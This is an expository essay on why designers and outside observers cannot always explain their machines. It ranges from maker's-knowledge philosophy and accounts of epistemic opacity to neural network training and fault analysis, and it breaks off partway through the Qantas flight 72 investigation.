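# When Designers Cannot Explain Their Machines: Opacity, Outside Observers and Machine Self-Report

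## What a designer can know about a machine

People regularly build machines whose behaviour they cannot fully explain. An engineer who designed every circuit of a medical pump or a flight computer may still be unable to tell, when it misbehaves, what state it was in or how it got there. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about what people know of a thing because they made it, and the pioneers of computing faced the same question about their machines. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, raise it again because their behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than rules written by a programmer.

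The builder of a machine often knows what it is doing, as people naturally assume. But this assumption treats several kinds of knowledge as one, though they come from different sources. A household example is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose a washing machine has finished its cycle and the door will not open. The result of pressing the door button depends on the machine's internal state, the condition at a given moment which, together with the next input, determines what the machine does next. This state includes the step the wash programme has reached, the reading of the water-level sensor, and a value in the controller's memory that marks the drum as full or drained. The manufacturer also has a specification, a statement of what the machine is supposed to do. It requires the door to stay locked while there is water in the drum and to open when there is none. The stuck door is a failure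 only relative to a requirement like this. The owner, the repairer and the engineer who designed the controller are all outside observers, people who study the machine without being the machine.

The engineer knows that the lock is meant to keep water off the floor. She also knows how the design works. Rising water squeezes the air in a thin hose, a sensor turns the pressure into a signal, and the controller releases the lock when the signal drops. She probably does not know how the factory put this particular machine together, so she does not know that an assembler pinched the hose. Even standing in the kitchen, she does not know what state the machine is in now. Its memory may hold the value for "full" although the drum is empty. She can answer questions about purpose and design at her desk, since she or her colleagues decided them. To find out how this machine was assembled, she needs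 to inspect it or check factory records. She also needs to measure its current state before someone pulls the plug and wipes the memory.

### Maker's knowledge

The best case for the natural view comes from an old tradition that historians call maker's knowledge, the knowledge someone is supposed to have of a thing because they made it. In *Truth in the Making*, Miner traces the tradition's roots to the theology of Thomas Aquinas and Nicholas of Cusa, and its influence to Bacon, Descartes and Hobbes.

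Thomas Hobbes stated the argument sharply in his *Six Lessons* of 1656. He held that we can demonstrate truths about a subject when we construct it ourselves, because we then only have to deduce the consequences of our own operations. Geometry is demonstrable because geometers draw their own lines and figures, and political philosophy is demonstrable because people make the commonwealth. Nobody made natural bodies, so we can only reason backwards from their effects to possible causes. Bermudo, in *Vico y Hobbes*, describes this as a reversal of the usual ranking of evidence, since it raises civil science to the level of mathematics and reduces natural science to hypothesis.

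Giambattista Vico reached a similar conclusion in 1710 with the principle that the true and the made are convertible. He argued, roughly, that to know a thing fully is to know how it comes to be out of its elements, and that only someone who puts the elements together knows this, so only the maker knows a thing fully. God, who made nature, therefore knows it fully, and human beings do not. A discussion of Vico in The New York Review of Books explains that nature is not wholly transparent to us, "for we did not make it".

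A washing machine falls on both sides of this distinction. The engineer constructs the control logic much as a geometer constructs a triangle. She specifies that the lock opens when the stored value is "drained", and she can deduce what follows. But she did not make rubber, copper or silicon, so a hose is a natural body to her, and on Hobbes's account she must reason from effects to causes, like anyone else, to learn whether it has a kink. Read strictly, the tradition supports her claim to know the machine's purpose and design, but it gives her no special authority about a particular copy or its present state.

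Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, offers a modern argument that is narrower and harder to reject. It concerns how our relation to kinds of artefact, such as cups and pencils, differs from our relation to a natural kind such as gold. Everyone might be ignorant of what makes something gold, and everything people believe about its nature might be false. She argues that the makers of artefacts, at least, have some protection against such ignorance and error about the kinds they make.

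1. Something is a cup only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a cup.
2. Nobody can intend to make a cup without a substantive idea of what a cup is, which settles what would count as success. Where there were earlier makers, the idea must largely match that of some group of them.
3. The intention is largely successful only if the object ends up with most of the features that the maker meant it to have as a cup.
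4. So wherever there is a cup, its maker has an idea of what cups are which the object largely bears out. Makers cannot all be ignorant of what a cup is, or massively wrong about it.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Thomasson defends this premise by imagining someone who claims to be making a "whitzool" but, when asked what that is, can only point at the result. We would doubt that such a person was intentionally making any kind of thing.

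Thomasson limits this conclusion in three ways. The protection weakens with distance from one's own time and tradition for loosely defined kinds such as bottles and keys, because their makers' ideas have changed over the centuries. Nobody can be certain of being a maker, since an elaborate deception is always conceivable. And an artefact's weight, flammability, chemistry and effects on the world remain as open to discovery as a rock's.

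The word "largely" is important for machines, though. In one of Thomasson's examples, a potter makes a cup with a gap in it, so it cannot hold liquid. It is still a cup, if a lousy one, and the potter still knows that cups are supposed to hold liquid. The argument doesn't imply that the potter has noticed the gap. Thomasson also counts as makers the designers of manufacturing machinery, and even customers who order goods to a close description, though they may never touch the object. Her argument supports makers' knowledge of a kind of object, but a broken washing machine's defect is usually something that sets it apart from others of its kind.

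Some philosophers dispute even this much. *Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege* disputes Thomasson's thesis but concedes its intuitive appeal, since it is hard to see who would have special knowledge of an artefact if its maker did not. If the critics are right, the designer's knowledge of purpose and design is less secure than it seems, and her position on the copy and the state is no better.

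### The drawing and the real machine

People who know a machine's design can easily think they know the machine itself. Section 193 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes how this happens. Someone who knows a machine, or has a drawing of it, is inclined to feel that its future movements are already in it, like objects lying in a drawer. An engineer can derive how a piston will move from a drawing of the crank and piston, but in doing so she ignores the possibility that the parts bend, break off or melt. Wittgenstein does not call this a mistake, because the drawing, or even the machine itself, is serving as a symbol of a certain way of moving, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that parts can melt. He observes that people generally remember that parts can distort when they want to predict what an actual machine will do. They go wrong when they assume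 that the actual machine's movements are as definite as those of the symbol.

Wittgenstein was interested in rules, and in the idea that a rule somehow already contains all its applications. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, traces his machine example to kinematics, the geometrical science of mechanisms that Franz Reuleaux developed in the nineteenth century and that Wittgenstein encountered while training as an engineer. In ordinary mechanics, whether a steel rod is rigid is an empirical question. Reuleaux made it a rule of kinematics that parts do not bend, so their shapes and arrangement completely determine how they move. On Gandon's reading, Wittgenstein objected to philosophers who treated this special case, in which people had agreed to ignore bending, as a general picture of how rules work, and had no objection to the kinematic rule itself.

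Much of what an engineer knows about a design is knowledge of the machine as symbol. This knowledge is real, and she can extend it at her desk because she leaves certain things out. A program is a symbol in the same sense. Someone who reads the washing machine's code and derives that the lock will open assumes that the memory still holds what the controller wrote to it and that the processor runs at its proper speed. Both assumptions can fail in ways the code does not show. Memory chips decay, and many processors slow themselves down when they get hot, so the same calculation can take longer in August than in January.

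Saul Kripke drew a further conclusion about real machines in a footnote to his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and more fully in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript. An ordinary calculator can't return the right product for every pair of numbers, because its memory is finite and it eventually breaks. Suppose an operation called "nultiplication" gives the ordinary product for numbers below some limit N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Multiplication and nultiplication agree on every problem that anyone will ever key in. The problem is to say what makes the calculator a multiplier rather than a nultiplier.

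A calculator malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics contains no facts about what a lump of matter is supposed to do. So physics alone cannot establish that the calculator would give the true product if it did not malfunction. Burgess puts this as a point about grammar. "This device is malfunctioning" does not express a physical property of the device, though adding "considered as an implementation of program T" perhaps makes it do so. Something other than the device then has to supply T. We rarely notice this because people designed the calculators we use, and the designers' intentions settle which program counts.

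The argument is still disputed. Edward Stabler replied in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that Kripke's criticism does not refute the usual theory of physical computation, and that the theory's defenders can show this without circular reasoning. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) nevertheless relies on the premise that no physical thing follows a mathematical rule in virtue of its physical properties alone. If Stabler is right, the facts about a device might determine what it computes without reference to its designer. In practice, though, engineers judge failure against a specification that people provide.

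Designing a machine automatically qualifies someone to decide whether it has gone wrong, but not to explain why. Suppose the washing machine's door stays locked for two minutes after the water has gone. The engineer can say whether this is a failure or a deliberate safety delay, and nobody could overrule her by inspecting the lock. If nobody intended the delay, she has no such authority on why it occurred in this machine. She may be wrong or have no idea, like the makers of a Qantas airliner's flight computer, who did not know in 2008 what had set off its false readings.

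Even a designer's authority about what she intended is limited. In section 185 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, a pupil who has learned to add 2 continues the series after 1000 with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher protests that he meant 1002. Wittgenstein allows that he did, but the teacher need never have thought about that step. His having meant it comes to something like the fact that he would have said 1002 if asked. A designer's intentions about cases she never considered are of this kind. If she can readily say what the door should do when the power fails with a centimetre of water in the drum and returns an hour later, it is fair to say that she meant it all along. If she has to think about it, she is adding to the specification rather than reporting it.

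### Lovelace, Turing and machines that learn

The discussion so far assumes that someone worked out in advance what the machine should do. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Read as a claim about knowledge, her remark seems to imply that a programmer already understands everything that happens in the computer.

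Alan Turing discussed her remark in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He reported that machines often took him by surprise. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that whoever grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. That assumption fails for any program of reasonable size, including one that a single person wrote line by line, because the author can write every instruction without working out everything that follows from them.

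Turing went further in his other reply, suggesting that instead of writing a program with all the abilities of an adult mind, one might write a simpler one, like a child's, and educate it with rewards and punishments. The teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although the teacher may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, a goal that he said takes a struggle to achieve.

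Neural networks are learning machines in his sense, and the teacher's ignorance comes from how they are trained. A network does arithmetic on numbers, which for a language model stand for fragments of words. Each unit multiplies its inputs by other numbers, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. A unit with inputs 2 and 3 and multipliers 0.5 and −0.1 computes 1 − 0.3 and passes on 0.7. The results feed into another layer, and so on through many layers, until the last one produces a probability for every fragment that might come next. The multipliers are called weights. A large language model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while it runs. Intermediate results like the 0.7 are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for each input.

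Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The training program takes a passage of existing text, has the network predict the next fragment, and compares the prediction with the fragment that actually follows. If the passage is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of one in a thousand, the error is large. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times on other text. Developers usually then train the network on examples of good answers, or on scores for the answers it produces, using the same sort of small adjustments.

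Engineers wrote the program that adjusts the weights, and they chose the text, the number of layers and the measure of error. But nobody wrote a rule about the capital of France. The network produces "Paris" because of weights whose values lowered the error during training, and no weight is labelled with its purpose. Lovelace's sentence is still true of the training procedure, which does exactly what its programmers knew how to order, but we learn very little from her sentence about the trained network.

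The washing machine's engineer was sure of the design but unsure of the copy in the kitchen. With a language model, hidden differences between copies are seldom the problem, because a copy normally has exactly the same weights as the original. Developers who hold the weights can also record every activation while the model runs, which gives them a far more complete reading of its internal state than anyone gets from a washing machine. But they don't understand the design as the engineer did, because they don't know what each part does or why it is there.

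Thomasson, following the philosopher Risto Hilpinen, denies that everything human activity produces is an artefact. Her example is a path worn across a field by many people taking the shortest way. Each meant only to get to the other side, and none intended to make a path. Developers do intend to make a text predictor, and they have a substantive idea of what one is, so they have maker's knowledge of the network under that description. The mechanisms inside it are more like the path, because they result from what the developers did but nobody had an idea of them beforehand.

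### Many designers

Few machines have a single designer, though it has been convenient to write as if each did. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea that a process can be too large for anyone to check, contrasts two ways of dividing work. In the first, Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of giant mathematical tables during the French Revolution by splitting it into steps that human computers could carry out without understanding the whole. A master mathematician could still, in principle, check every step, and Babbage took the arrangement as a model for his calculating engine. In the second, which comes from Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776), the number of people who contribute to the belongings of an ordinary day-labourer "exceeds all computation", and nobody oversees or surveys the whole process.

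Modern machines are closer to the labourer's belongings than to Prony's tables. The washing machine's engineer buys her sensor from one firm and her processor from another, and translates her code with a tool that a third group wrote. She knows what each is supposed to do and takes the rest on trust. Even more people contribute to a language model, including the people who built the chips, the teams that filtered the text and wrote the training code, the raters who scored answers, and the millions of people who wrote the text, most of whom did not know they were contributing to a machine.

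The members of an organisation sometimes know together what none of them knows alone, and an inquiry can then combine their knowledge. But someone first has to work out which pieces bear on the failure, which is hard without some idea of the cause. This is hardest when the fault lies in the interaction between two parts. If a sensor reports slightly late and a controller doesn't wait quite long enough, each may still meet its own specification, and then neither team will find anything wrong with its own work.

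## What it means for a system to be opaque

Philosophers of science call a process epistemically opaque when people cannot follow how it reaches its result. Paul Humphreys brought the term into use in his work on computer simulations, programs that calculate step by step how a modelled system, such as the Earth's climate, changes over time. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, he called many simulations opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most of the steps between start and finish. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif discusses this alongside the account of transparency in *Extending Ourselves*, where transparency means being able to break a process into steps that are methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination.

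Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, went on to distinguish a weaker and a stronger sense of the term:

- A process is epistemically opaque to X at time t if and only if, at t, there is some epistemically relevant element of it that X does not know.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

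X is usually a person, though Humphreys wrote "cognitive agent", which leaves room for others.

One unknown element is enough to make a system opaque in the weaker sense, but this opacity can disappear. The stuck washing machine stops being opaque to its engineer, at least as far as the door goes, when she finds the pinched hose. Essential opacity doesn't go away like this. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, treats it as the special case in which a person's fixed limits keep the knowledge out of reach. He also argues that opacity comes in degrees, since two people can know different amounts about the same process.

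A process can be essentially opaque even if each of its steps can be known. Climate researchers have run HadCM3, a British climate model, through 400 simulated years in half-hour steps, about seven million steps in all. Somebody who could check a step in an hour would need about 800 years of nonstop work, and a real check would take much longer because each step updates the state of the atmosphere and the ocean. She could check any one calculation but not all of them. Humphreys thought that groups face this limit too, and that it differs from the ignorance that arises when scientists divide a long job among themselves.

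### Which elements matter

Both definitions depend on the phrase "epistemically relevant". Without it, every process would be opaque to everyone, since nobody knows the path of each electron through a chip. Humphreys did not define the phrase, and said only that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. Mathematicians, for example, may disagree about whether a step in a proof is a necessary part of the justification or too trivial to mention. Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether someone who uses a scientific instrument must know how it works to know that it shows something real.

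In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) finds this too vague. What is worth knowing about a process depends on what an investigator is trying to find out, so the kind of process cannot settle it. But if only a person's own interests counted, a process would be transparent to anyone who didn't care about it. He also poses a dilemma about how to divide a simulation into pieces. Large pieces, such as the state of the model on each date, clearly matter, but scientists can read them off the output. Nobody can know every individual addition and multiplication, but it is doubtful that each one matters.

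In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed that the relevant steps in a simulation are those that justify its result, so a simulation is opaque when nobody can survey all of them. Beisbart takes this to mean that nobody can check the calculation by hand. He accepts that this definition avoids the dilemma, since the whole calculation is too long to check however we divide it, but objects that it merely restates the familiar computing problem of checking whether a program has solved its equations correctly.

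The dilemma is much less serious once someone states the question they want answered. An engineer who asks why a door is stuck needs to know about the hose, not the paint. Someone who has been refused a loan may want to know what would have changed the bank's decision. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opaque algorithms can undermine people's autonomy by hiding this information, even if the algorithms are reliable and fair. It therefore seems best to treat opacity as relative to a question, as well as to a person and a time. A bank official might know why the rule exists but not why it led the bank to refuse this applicant.

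### Four refinements

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), classified opacity by its source. Companies and governments may keep an algorithm secret. People may lack the skill to read code. Or the algorithm may work at a scale and in a way that don't fit human reasoning, so that even experts with full access struggle to understand it. Her classification is more useful than Humphreys's definitions for anyone who wants a remedy, because disclosure can fix secrecy and education can fix a lack of skill, but neither does much about the third source.

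Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), asked instead which part of a system someone does not know: the algorithm (the general procedure the system follows), the code that implements it, or the particular run, with the data and hardware actually involved. A programmer can know the algorithm and the code thoroughly and still not know that a memory chip changed one digit during a run. Humphreys's definitions would class the process as opaque to her, but would not distinguish her position from that of someone who has never seen the code.

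Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation in a simulation. Humphreys would have to call the simulation transparent to her. But she may not see which earlier values explain a later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone differently. Beisbart concludes that she can know all the steps and still lack understanding. He therefore calls the use of a method opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and just run it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose.

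On this account, knowing why a simulation gave a result is often easier than understanding the result. Scientists can know that HadCM3 gave a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100 because it started from certain conditions, followed certain equations, and solved them accurately enough. To understand the figure, they would also need to work out how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have produced 0.32 metres instead. One objection is that they can change the treatment of clouds and run the program again. Beisbart replies that reruns take a lot of computing time and that the intuition scientists gain from them is mostly qualitative. He is probably right that this leaves the simulation opaque in his sense. But a simulation is opaque in that sense if it is merely difficult to understand, so faster computers should make the same simulation less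 opaque.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that people's limits cannot explain all opacity in simulations and machine learning, because some of it neither arises from those limits nor responds to changes in them. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent. Lost information might cause this kind of opacity. Suppose a controller adds two sensor readings, stores the total and erases the readings. If the total is 7, the readings could have been 3 and 4 or 2 and 5, and nobody can recover them from the total, however clever they are.

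Humphreys's definition would presumably make this case essentially opaque, since what is impossible for everyone is impossible for any given person. But the definition would direct attention to the person's nature, when the problem is that the controller kept no record. In practice, it would help to give the controller a larger memory rather than to find a better investigator.

### Three cases

The accounts are easiest to compare by applying them to the same three examples. In the first, a lender gives each applicant a point for each of four facts, such as two years in the same job, and refuses anyone with fewer than three points. It keeps this rule secret. In the second, scientists run a climate simulation for weeks, and anyone can download the code. In the third, a company publishes all the weights of a trained language model.

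| Account | Secret scoring rule | Long simulation, published code | Neural network, public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys, opacity | Opaque to applicants, not to the lender | Opaque to everyone, if single calculations matter | Opaque to everyone, if single calculations matter |
| Humphreys, essential opacity | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Burrell | Secrecy | Lack of skill for most people, scale for experts | Lack of skill for most people, scale for experts |
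| Creel | Applicants lack the algorithm, the code and the run | Mainly the run is hard to know | The learned algorithm is unknown, and so is how the weights realise it |
| Beisbart | Hardly opaque | Very opaque | Very opaque, perhaps more than the simulation |
| Alvarado | Depends on what the applicant can find out | May remain for any observer | May remain for any observer |

Beisbart's verdict on the scoring rule follows from his choice of observer, a scientist who set up the method and so already knows the rule. His account fits researchers' difficulties, but it isn't much use to the applicant, whose problem Burrell describes better.

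Humphreys's definitions treat the simulation and the network alike, although they are opaque in different ways. Programmers gave the simulation's variables their meanings, so a scientist who looks up a number knows that it stands for, say, the temperature of a patch of ocean. Nobody assigned meanings to the network's activations. Greif reports that Florian Boge distinguishes between not seeing how a model operates and not seeing what it represents. Boge thinks machine learning is especially prone to the second kind of opacity, because nobody can trace the features a network has learned back to the process by which it learned them.

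Publishing the weights may also leave out something relevant. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, call an algorithm opaque to someone who lacks justification for its input, its procedure or its output, and they count ignorance of the training data as opacity of input. The company in the example could publish every weight and still withhold the training text. Kubyshkina and Petrolo's clause about output is less convincing. They apply it to a user who knows that two photographs show the same face when the network classifies them as different faces. By that standard, a thermometer would be opaque to the person who deliberately miscalibrated it, merely because she has no reason to believe its reading.

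### Complexity, unpredictability, randomness and secrecy

A system can be complicated or unpredictable without being opaque, though people often use the word loosely for both. A mechanical watch with several hundred parts is complicated, but a good watchmaker knows what each part does and why the hands move as they do. A doorbell is unpredictable because nobody knows when the next visitor will come, but everyone in the house knows why it rings.

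A random process can still have a predictable result. One common sorting program picks an item at random from a list, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and repeats this on each part until everything is in order. Its choices vary from run to run, but the finished list is always the same, and a student can follow every step. Secrecy can also occur without opacity. A thief may know exactly how a combination padlock works and why his last attempt failed, and lack only the combination.

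The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is opaque even though its rules are public and very simple and chance plays no part. The game uses a grid of squares that are either live or dead. In each round, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead square comes to life if exactly three are, and all other squares are dead in the next round. One starting pattern of five live squares takes 1,103 rounds to settle down. Anyone who has run the pattern once can predict the next run perfectly, but it is still hard to say why it takes 1,103 rounds and not 200. Beisbart uses the game to illustrate how simple states and rules can produce outcomes that people find very hard to understand.

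### Is inscrutability a choice?

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that people who call software inscrutable make a category error, because they look for understanding in the mechanism and overlook the humans who designed it and put it to use. He rejects the view, which the strict definitions might suggest, that opacity is a fact about certain machines that their owners can do nothing about. Somebody decided, for a reason, that the system was fit for a purpose. Outsiders can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and what tests they ran. Kroll considers it malpractice if the owner cannot answer.

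Outsiders can also learn a lot from a system's inputs and outputs. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to rate how likely arrestees are to be arrested again, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll also rejects randomness as an excuse, since engineers can make even a program that uses random numbers repeat its runs exactly.

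Much of this is right, and it fully resolves the case of the secret scoring rule, because the lender could publish the rule. But inspecting a system's purpose does not reveal the cause of a particular output. An investigator can learn from a specification what the output should have been, from tests what happened in the cases someone tried, and from an audit such as ProPublica's what pattern holds over many cases. She may still not know which internal state produced the output in front of her. The makers of the Qantas flight computer were in much the same position.

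Kroll admits that it is hard to tell why a particular advertisement reached a particular person at a particular time, and he calls this a design choice. Perhaps it is, but that doesn't explain why the person saw the advertisement. Designers also don't always have a transparent alternative that does the same job. Nobody knows how to write by hand a set of rules that matches a large language model, so a company that wants what the model does must accept the opacity or go without. Kroll could say that it should sometimes go without, which is a serious position. He also thinks policy should demand evidence that a system suits its purpose, rather than an explanation of each thing it does. This is reasonable for deciding whether to allow a system, but it gives little help to someone trying to find out why one failed.

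Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, describes opacity as the inability of a responsible person to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a useful output. This ignorance is practical, and he suggests modelling it as a trade-off between the value of the output and the cost of surveying the process. Kroll's advertisement fits this model. If an engineer would need a day to trace one advertisement that earned a fraction of a cent, the company will leave it unexplained. It might find the day worthwhile if the advertisement had caused a lawsuit.

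Schliesser also expects skilled checking to become more expensive as AI systems solve the easier problems, because people will understand the surrounding subject less well. He discusses remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao about AI systems that reach answers without the usual process of discovery. Mathematicians learn a good deal from that process, including from its dead ends. Machines that check other machines would need checking and repair too, and Schliesser expects them to be opaque as well.

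The trade-off cannot account for all opacity. If a controller adds two sensor readings together and erases them, no amount of spending will recover them. Schliesser allows that opacity may sometimes come from the world rather than from what people are willing to pay for. His *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to failures of language models but leaves open how much of the models' opacity is due to cost.

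Checking a program's output can be much easier than surveying the process that produced it. If a program is meant to find the factors of a very large number, anyone with a computer can multiply its answers together to see whether they are right, without knowing how the program works. For many users this is enough. But if the product is wrong, the engineer who has to repair the program can't tell from the multiplication what went wrong inside it, and must still investigate.

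## Why experts sometimes cannot find the cause of a failure

An engineer explaining a failure starts from something people noticed, such as a locked door, and looks for the defect that led to it. Computer scientists who study reliability, notably Algirdas Avižienis and Jean-Claude Laprie, divide the path from defect to failure into stages. A fault is a defect in the machine, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that others can see. In the washing machine, the fault was the pinched hose, the error was the value "full" in the controller's memory when the drum was empty, and the failure was the door that would not open.

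A fault doesn't always cause a failure. The hose may have been kinked for years without causing trouble until an unusually full load trapped the air in it. Engineers call a fault dormant while it has no effect, and call the event that activates it the trigger. An error can also disappear before it does any harm. If the controller takes a fresh reading before anyone presses the door button, the owner never learns that the old value was wrong.

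The chain can also run from one part to the next. When a sensor sends a false reading, the sensor has failed, but the larger machine only has a fault. That fault may cause an error in the computer that relies on the sensor, and then a failure of the whole machine. Engineers can therefore sometimes prevent an accident by breaking the chain at a later step, even if they never learn where it began.

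### How a cause gets lost

The error is often the first part of the chain to disappear. A computer constantly overwrites its memory, so the state that led to the failure may last only a fraction of a second. People also accidentally erase it when they restart a stuck machine.

An investigator can still learn about a vanished state if she can reproduce it. This may require the same inputs in the same order, with the same timing and perhaps at the same temperature, and she usually doesn't know which of these mattered. If she can't reproduce the state, she depends on records. Somebody chose in advance what the machine would record, usually with known kinds of failure in mind, so the records are likely to be thinnest for unexpected failures.

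Even with good records, the cause of a failure can be hard to see when it lies in how several parts affected one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that we should expect such accidents in certain systems, however carefully people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one step quickly follows another, leaving little time to stop and think.

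Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply.

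Investigators, who had the plant's records and far more time than the operators, eventually worked out what had happened at Three Mile Island. Perrow's account therefore seems better at explaining why people are baffled during an accident than why experts are still baffled years later. But it also explains why analysis before an accident misses so much. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three, and nobody examines them all.

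Looking for a failure can also make it disappear. Suppose two parts of a shop's program each add one sale to a running count. Both read the count as 10, add one, and write 11, although the count should be 12. This happens only if the second part reads the count before the first has written its result, which programmers call a race condition. A programmer who suspects this may add an instruction that prints a message at each step. Printing takes time, and the delay keeps the second part from reading the count too early, so the count comes out right until she removes the instruction.

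Jim Gray, an engineer at Tandem Computers, popularized the name "Heisenbug" in his 1985 report *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* A Heisenbug, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, is a fault that may not recur when someone repeats the same steps. Gray contrasted it with a Bohrbug, named after the solid atom in Niels Bohr's model, which recurs every time. He checked the error logs of several dozen systems for a program in which a second copy took over and tried again whenever the first stopped. Only one of 132 software faults stopped the second copy too.

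That ratio probably doesn't hold for software in general, since Tandem had already tested this program and testing mostly removes Bohrbugs. Gray wanted to keep computers running, so it was good news for him that a second attempt nearly always worked. The result is less welcome to someone who wants to know what went wrong, because the second attempt works by leaving the bad state behind.

### Qantas flight 72

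On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear weather. At 12:40 local time the autopilot disconnected, and the crew began to get brief warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast. Two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. Almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. The aircraft descended 690 feet before it began to climb back. Within three minutes it pitched down again, less violently. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. Of the 315 people on board, at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, twelve of them seriously.

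The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), a government agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, spent three years on the case and traced the dive to two separate faults. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), fully explains one fault but only partly explains the other.

The fault that the investigators could explain was in the flight control computers. These need to know the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, because a wing stalls if the angle is too large. Three sensor units each supplied a reading. For most quantities the computers took the middle one of the three values, so a single wild value made no difference. The positions of the angle sensors caused aerodynamic problems with this method, so for the angle of attack Airbus had the computers use the average of units 1 and 2, after checking all three against one another. The check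 worked as follows:

1. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
2. When the 1.2 seconds were up, they accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 as valid.
3. A single false spike did no harm, because it lasted less than a second and was over by then.
4. If another spike was present 1.2 seconds after the start of the first, the computers took it for a real reading.

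Unit 1 sent a false reading of 50.6 degrees at such a moment. The computers averaged it with the normal reading from unit 2 and got 26 degrees, although the middle value of the three units' readings would have been normal. The computers then pushed the nose down, as Airbus had designed them to do when an aircraft is about to stall.

Airbus wrote this algorithm in 1991 and 1992 to fix a different problem found in flight tests. Its engineers reviewed one another's work, carried out a safety assessment and ran simulations, but none of this exposed the weakness. The ATSB thought they would realistically have simulated two spikes 1.2 seconds apart only if they had already suspected that such spikes were a problem. Finding the weakness was much easier after the accident, because the flight recorder had captured spikes. Airbus confirmed by simulation that spikes of that size could produce the dive.

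The second fault was in the sensor unit, which Northrop Grumman had made. The unit sends each measurement as 32 bits, eight of which are a label identifying the quantity. The investigators found that the unit's processor had intermittently put the label of one quantity on the value of another, so an altitude reading, for instance, might be sent as an angle of attack.

They could even say roughly where in the processor this happened. The unit's checks for impossible readings had not caught the false values, which suggested that the mix-up came after those checks. But it must have come before the unit added the parity bit, an extra digit at the end of each message that lets a receiver detect damage, because every false message carried a correct one. Northrop Grumman listed 24 ways in which values and labels might get crossed between these two steps, and ruled out or doubted all but one. The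 remaining possibility involved a queue in which several quantities shared the same memory. It could explain many of the spikes, but not some false warnings about the heating of the aircraft's probes, or the spikes in another group of measurements.

The unit was supposed to detect its own failures, and Northrop Grumman had estimated that its built-in tests would catch 98.5 per cent of those in the processor section. But the company had not designed any of the tests to catch a valid label on the wrong value. One test checked the output wiring by sending a dummy message and reading it back, but did not check the real measurements. The unit also failed to store the fault messages that should have shown investigators which tests it had failed, apparently because the same disturbance had disrupted its memory. After a restart, it worked normally again.

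That left the question of what had set it off. The investigators took the possible triggers one at a time.

| Possible trigger | Main evidence | Verdict of the ATSB |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted software | The software was intact when engineers checked it afterwards | Very unlikely |
| Software bug | Most other units ran the same software without this failure | Very unlikely |
| Hardware fault, such as a loose connection | Inspection and testing found no damage | Very unlikely |
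| Heat, vibration or dirt | The unit passed tests close to its design limits, and the flights were normal | Very unlikely |
| Interference from the aircraft's own systems | Tests found nothing, but could not recreate the exact conditions of the flights | Unlikely |
| Interference from phones, laptops or cargo | Far stronger signals had no effect in tests | Very unlikely |
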